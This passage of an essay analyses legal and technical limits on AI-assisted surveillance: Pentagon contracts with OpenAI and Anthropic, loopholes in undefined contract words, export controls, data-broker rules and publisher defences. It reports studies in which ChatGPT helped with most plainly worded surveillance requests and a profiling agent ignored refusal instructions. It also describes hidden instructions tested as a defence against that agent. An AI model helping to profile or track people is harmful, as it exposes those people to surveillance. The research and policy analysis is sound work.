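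The argument also assumes that elected lawmakers have set the limits, but for purchased data they mostly have not. Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its legal reasons for considering these purchases constitutional, and that no independent court has reviewed them. Until a court does, "any lawful use" means in practice any use that the government's own lawyers approve.

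Contracts are still a poor substitute for legislation. The parties negotiate them in private and can change them whenever both agree, and the people whose data is at stake have no say. Laperruque, who wants stronger limits, thinks public debate should settle the matter, not "opaque contract provisions".

### OpenAI's wording

At the end of February OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

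The contract's wording helps to explain the difference. The terms OpenAI first published barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing laws and orders. Such a clause adds little to the law, and Laperruque notes that the same authorities had permitted bulk collection of Americans' phone records for a decade.

After criticism, OpenAI published an addendum on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial data. The addendum also excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the system. Covering commercial data is an improvement, and so is excluding the agencies that use it most. But Laperruque asks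 whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its searches, and whether OpenAI will keep the exclusion.

OpenAI says its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because it runs the model in the cloud with its own safety systems. That should give it more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed such protections as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

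### How undefined words decide what a contract bars

Contracts and public promises about surveillance rely on ordinary words that government lawyers may read narrowly. The table applies two readings to invented examples.

| Use of the model | Disputed word | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 500 American activists from their posts | "Mass" | Barred | Allowed, because 500 people are too few |
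| Search location records already bought, to find who attended a protest | "Surveillance" | Barred | Allowed, because only collection counts |
| Analyse a foreign app's data that includes some Americans | "Intentionally" | Barred | Allowed, because the Americans are incidental |
| Score the posts of foreign students in the United States | "Domestic" | Barred, because it happens in the country | Allowed, because they are not "U.S. persons" |
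| Search the messages of everyone in a foreign city | "Domestic" | Allowed | Allowed |

A contract that prohibits mass surveillance could easily define "mass" with a number. When the Justice Department restricted sales of Americans' data to China and several other countries in 2025, it defined bulk location data as records from more than 1,000 American devices, and a contract could use the same threshold. Without a threshold, an agency can divide a large search into small ones and say that none of them was mass surveillance.

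The American government has maintained for more than a decade that "surveillance" covers collecting communications but not searching them afterwards. This narrow reading would exempt nearly everything an extraction model does, since the model works on text that somebody has already collected. OpenAI's addendum mentions the "use" of commercial data, which counts against this reading, but only where the use amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring. A lawyer could argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following someone over time, so a single query for everyone who visited a particular mosque would be neither.

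The word "intentionally" may exclude the most people from protection. Laperruque returns to the Muslim prayer app with 98 million users whose location data the military bought. If only 1% of those users were Americans, the military would have data on 980,000 Americans and could still say that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

Ambiguity in the contract favours the Pentagon. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but it would first have to learn of the breach and then risk paying damages if a court preferred the narrow reading. Definitions would be easy to add and would let OpenAI's staff and outside lawyers check what the company has ruled out.

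### People outside the United States

These clauses do not protect the people in the table's last row under any reading. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) observes that even Anthropic objected only to surveillance inside the United States. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon explicitly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. This distinction follows American law, which gives foreigners abroad almost no constitutional protection against interception.

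The gap also affects people who live in America. The main foreign-intelligence statute counts citizens and permanent residents as "U.S. persons", but not people on student or work visas. The State Department reportedly planned to use AI to screen these visa holders' posts.

Irion doubts that contracts will restrain military surveillance of anyone, and thinks only limits built into the models would be reliable. She also calls for binding international rules on privacy in the use of AI, and wants the EU to demand the same safeguards for its citizens that Americans receive. The demand for equal safeguards is more realistic than the call for international rules, because the EU can use its control over commercial data flows in negotiations, while most international agreements make an exception for national security.

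### Whether models decline

Limits built into a model would apply even when the provider can't see the request. But in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. The researchers chose the requests for variety, not to represent typical use.

Chen and colleagues built an agent that profiles a person from a name and an affiliation, then tested whether a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks would stop it. They tried the instruction with four models at four stages of the agent's work. It blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the other, GPT-4o's reasoning stage, it blocked 6.88% of 510 requests, or about 35 of the 7,600 requests made overall. Some of those 35 may have been malformed answers, which the researchers also counted as blocked requests.

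These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may refuse more. But each stage, such as scoring web pages for relevance or extracting facts from them, still looks like ordinary office work. The disease-control agency's experience suggests that legitimate users of a stricter model would soon ask for exemptions.

### Models that run privately

Usage policies, account bans and refusals all depend on a provider that stays involved. Someone who downloads GLiNER2 or a Qwen model can run it without an account and without sending requests to a provider.

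Anthropic's position with Claude Gov, a closed model, was somewhat like an open-weight developer's, because it had handed over a working copy that it could neither observe nor change. Its remaining influence came from the Pentagon's need for future versions, which is why the appeals court's majority thought the company could still affect military systems. Users of an open-weight model don't depend on one supplier in this way, since another developer will probably release a better model. An agency that objects to vendors' conditions therefore has a good reason to prefer open weights, and the dispute may have strengthened that reason.

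### Export controls

Export controls apply to sellers, so they can work even when no one can see how the customer uses a product. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states, keeps a common list of military and dual-use goods that its members control through their own laws. Two entries come close to covering text extraction. One, added in 2013, covers systems that operate on national-scale internet networks, extract and index the content of messages, search that content by personal details, and map people's relationships. The other, added in 2019, covers software that police use to search data from communications companies by details such as names or group affiliations, and then to map networks or track people's movements.

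GLiNER2 can perform some of the same steps, but neither entry appears to cover it, because both apply only to products "specially designed" for their purpose. The list also exempts software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction, so a freely downloadable model would generally be exempt even if its functions matched an entry.

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation includes these entries and adds a wider rule for cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who discover such a purpose through their own checks must tell the authorities.

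The words "extracting" and "analysing" fit extraction models well, but "specially designed" again excludes general ones. If a European company combined GLiNER2 with a schema for protest organisers and a connection to intercepted messages, and sold the package to a foreign police force, the rule would probably apply. It probably would not apply if the company sold the same police a general extraction product, although an officer could write the missing schema in a few minutes. The legal test depends on how the product is designed, but most of the design that turns a general-purpose extraction model into a surveillance tool happens after the sale.

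Under a broader test that covered every tool able to extract names, a hospital abroad would have to apply for a licence to redact its records. Companies and governments outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could still supply the same tools. China is not a member, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Export controls are therefore better suited to finished surveillance systems, which have few sellers, who know their customers.

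### Limits on brokers and platforms

An extraction model is useless without text or records to run it on, so limits on data can restrict people who use open-weight models in private. Such limits can also protect people without anyone having to judge what a model is for.

Some American rules already restrict data brokers, but they tend to exempt sales to the American government. The Justice Department's 2025 rule limits bulk sales to certain foreign countries but not to American agencies. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, bars the brokers Gravy Analytics and Venntel from selling sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The pending bills on government purchases would close that gap. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start processing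 these requests in August 2026. The act helps people who know about it and make a request, but it does not cover publicly available information, such as their posts.

Social media platforms can restrict bulk access to posts. In 2016 Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off access for Geofeedia, a company that had marketed its monitoring of protests to police, after the ACLU obtained records about the company. Companies can still copy pages without permission through ordinary accounts. In 2023 Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on over 600,000 people.

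Limits on each account slow this down less than they might seem to. Suppose that a platform lets an account view 500 profiles a day. Copying 100 million profiles would take 200,000 days of viewing for one account, but only about five days for 38,000 accounts:

100,000,000 / 500 / 38,000 ≈ 5.3

The platform therefore also has to detect the fake accounts. Even then, the limit hardly affects an investigator interested in one person. The limit can also hinder public health work, since Parekh and colleagues needed millions of tweets for their epidemic monitoring. A platform that closes bulk access has to decide which researchers to readmit, and a government may demand the same access.

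Platforms themselves also analyse their users' posts. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large platforms with built-in AI features and found that half explicitly allowed those features to draw on what users had published. They also found that, in some cases, AI search tools still displayed personal details after people had deleted the original posts. They reported these cases to the companies, and only one indicated that it intended to fix the problem.

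### Publishing less identifying detail

People can try to protect what they publish by making it harder for a model to read. Chen and colleagues tested two such defences against their agent: hidden instructions meant to distract the model and invented facts meant to mislead it. Neither worked more than 0.23% of the time with any of the four models, and combining them never worked.

Removing information at the source is more promising, because a model can't extract information that was never published. Of the 49 PDFs and 49 images that the agent collected, 15 PDFs revealed their author or the software that produced them, and seven images still contained metadata such as the camera model or location. A university or platform could delete this metadata automatically when someone uploads a file. Chen and colleagues also suggest that publishers use initials in award announcements where full names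 are unnecessary, and stop linking a person's profiles on different sites without permission.

They did not test how much these measures would reduce the accuracy of a profile. Removing names alone is unlikely to be enough, since Lermen and colleagues' agent identified most of the Hacker News users without them. A publisher would also have to remove many details about jobs, places and interests, which might make a research interview or a court decision much less useful.

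Deleting personal information after publication sometimes works. In a study with 30 volunteers, Chen and colleagues gave participants a report of where the agent had found each fact about them, then helped several send erasure requests to the publishers. Some of the original pages were taken down, along with copies on other sites. A list of sources makes such requests easier, so an agent that threatens people's privacy can also help protect it. However, people still have to find every copy, and a publisher may refuse. Web archives may keep an older version, and a request to a university cannot remove anything from an employer's email archive or an intelligence agency's store of intercepted calls.
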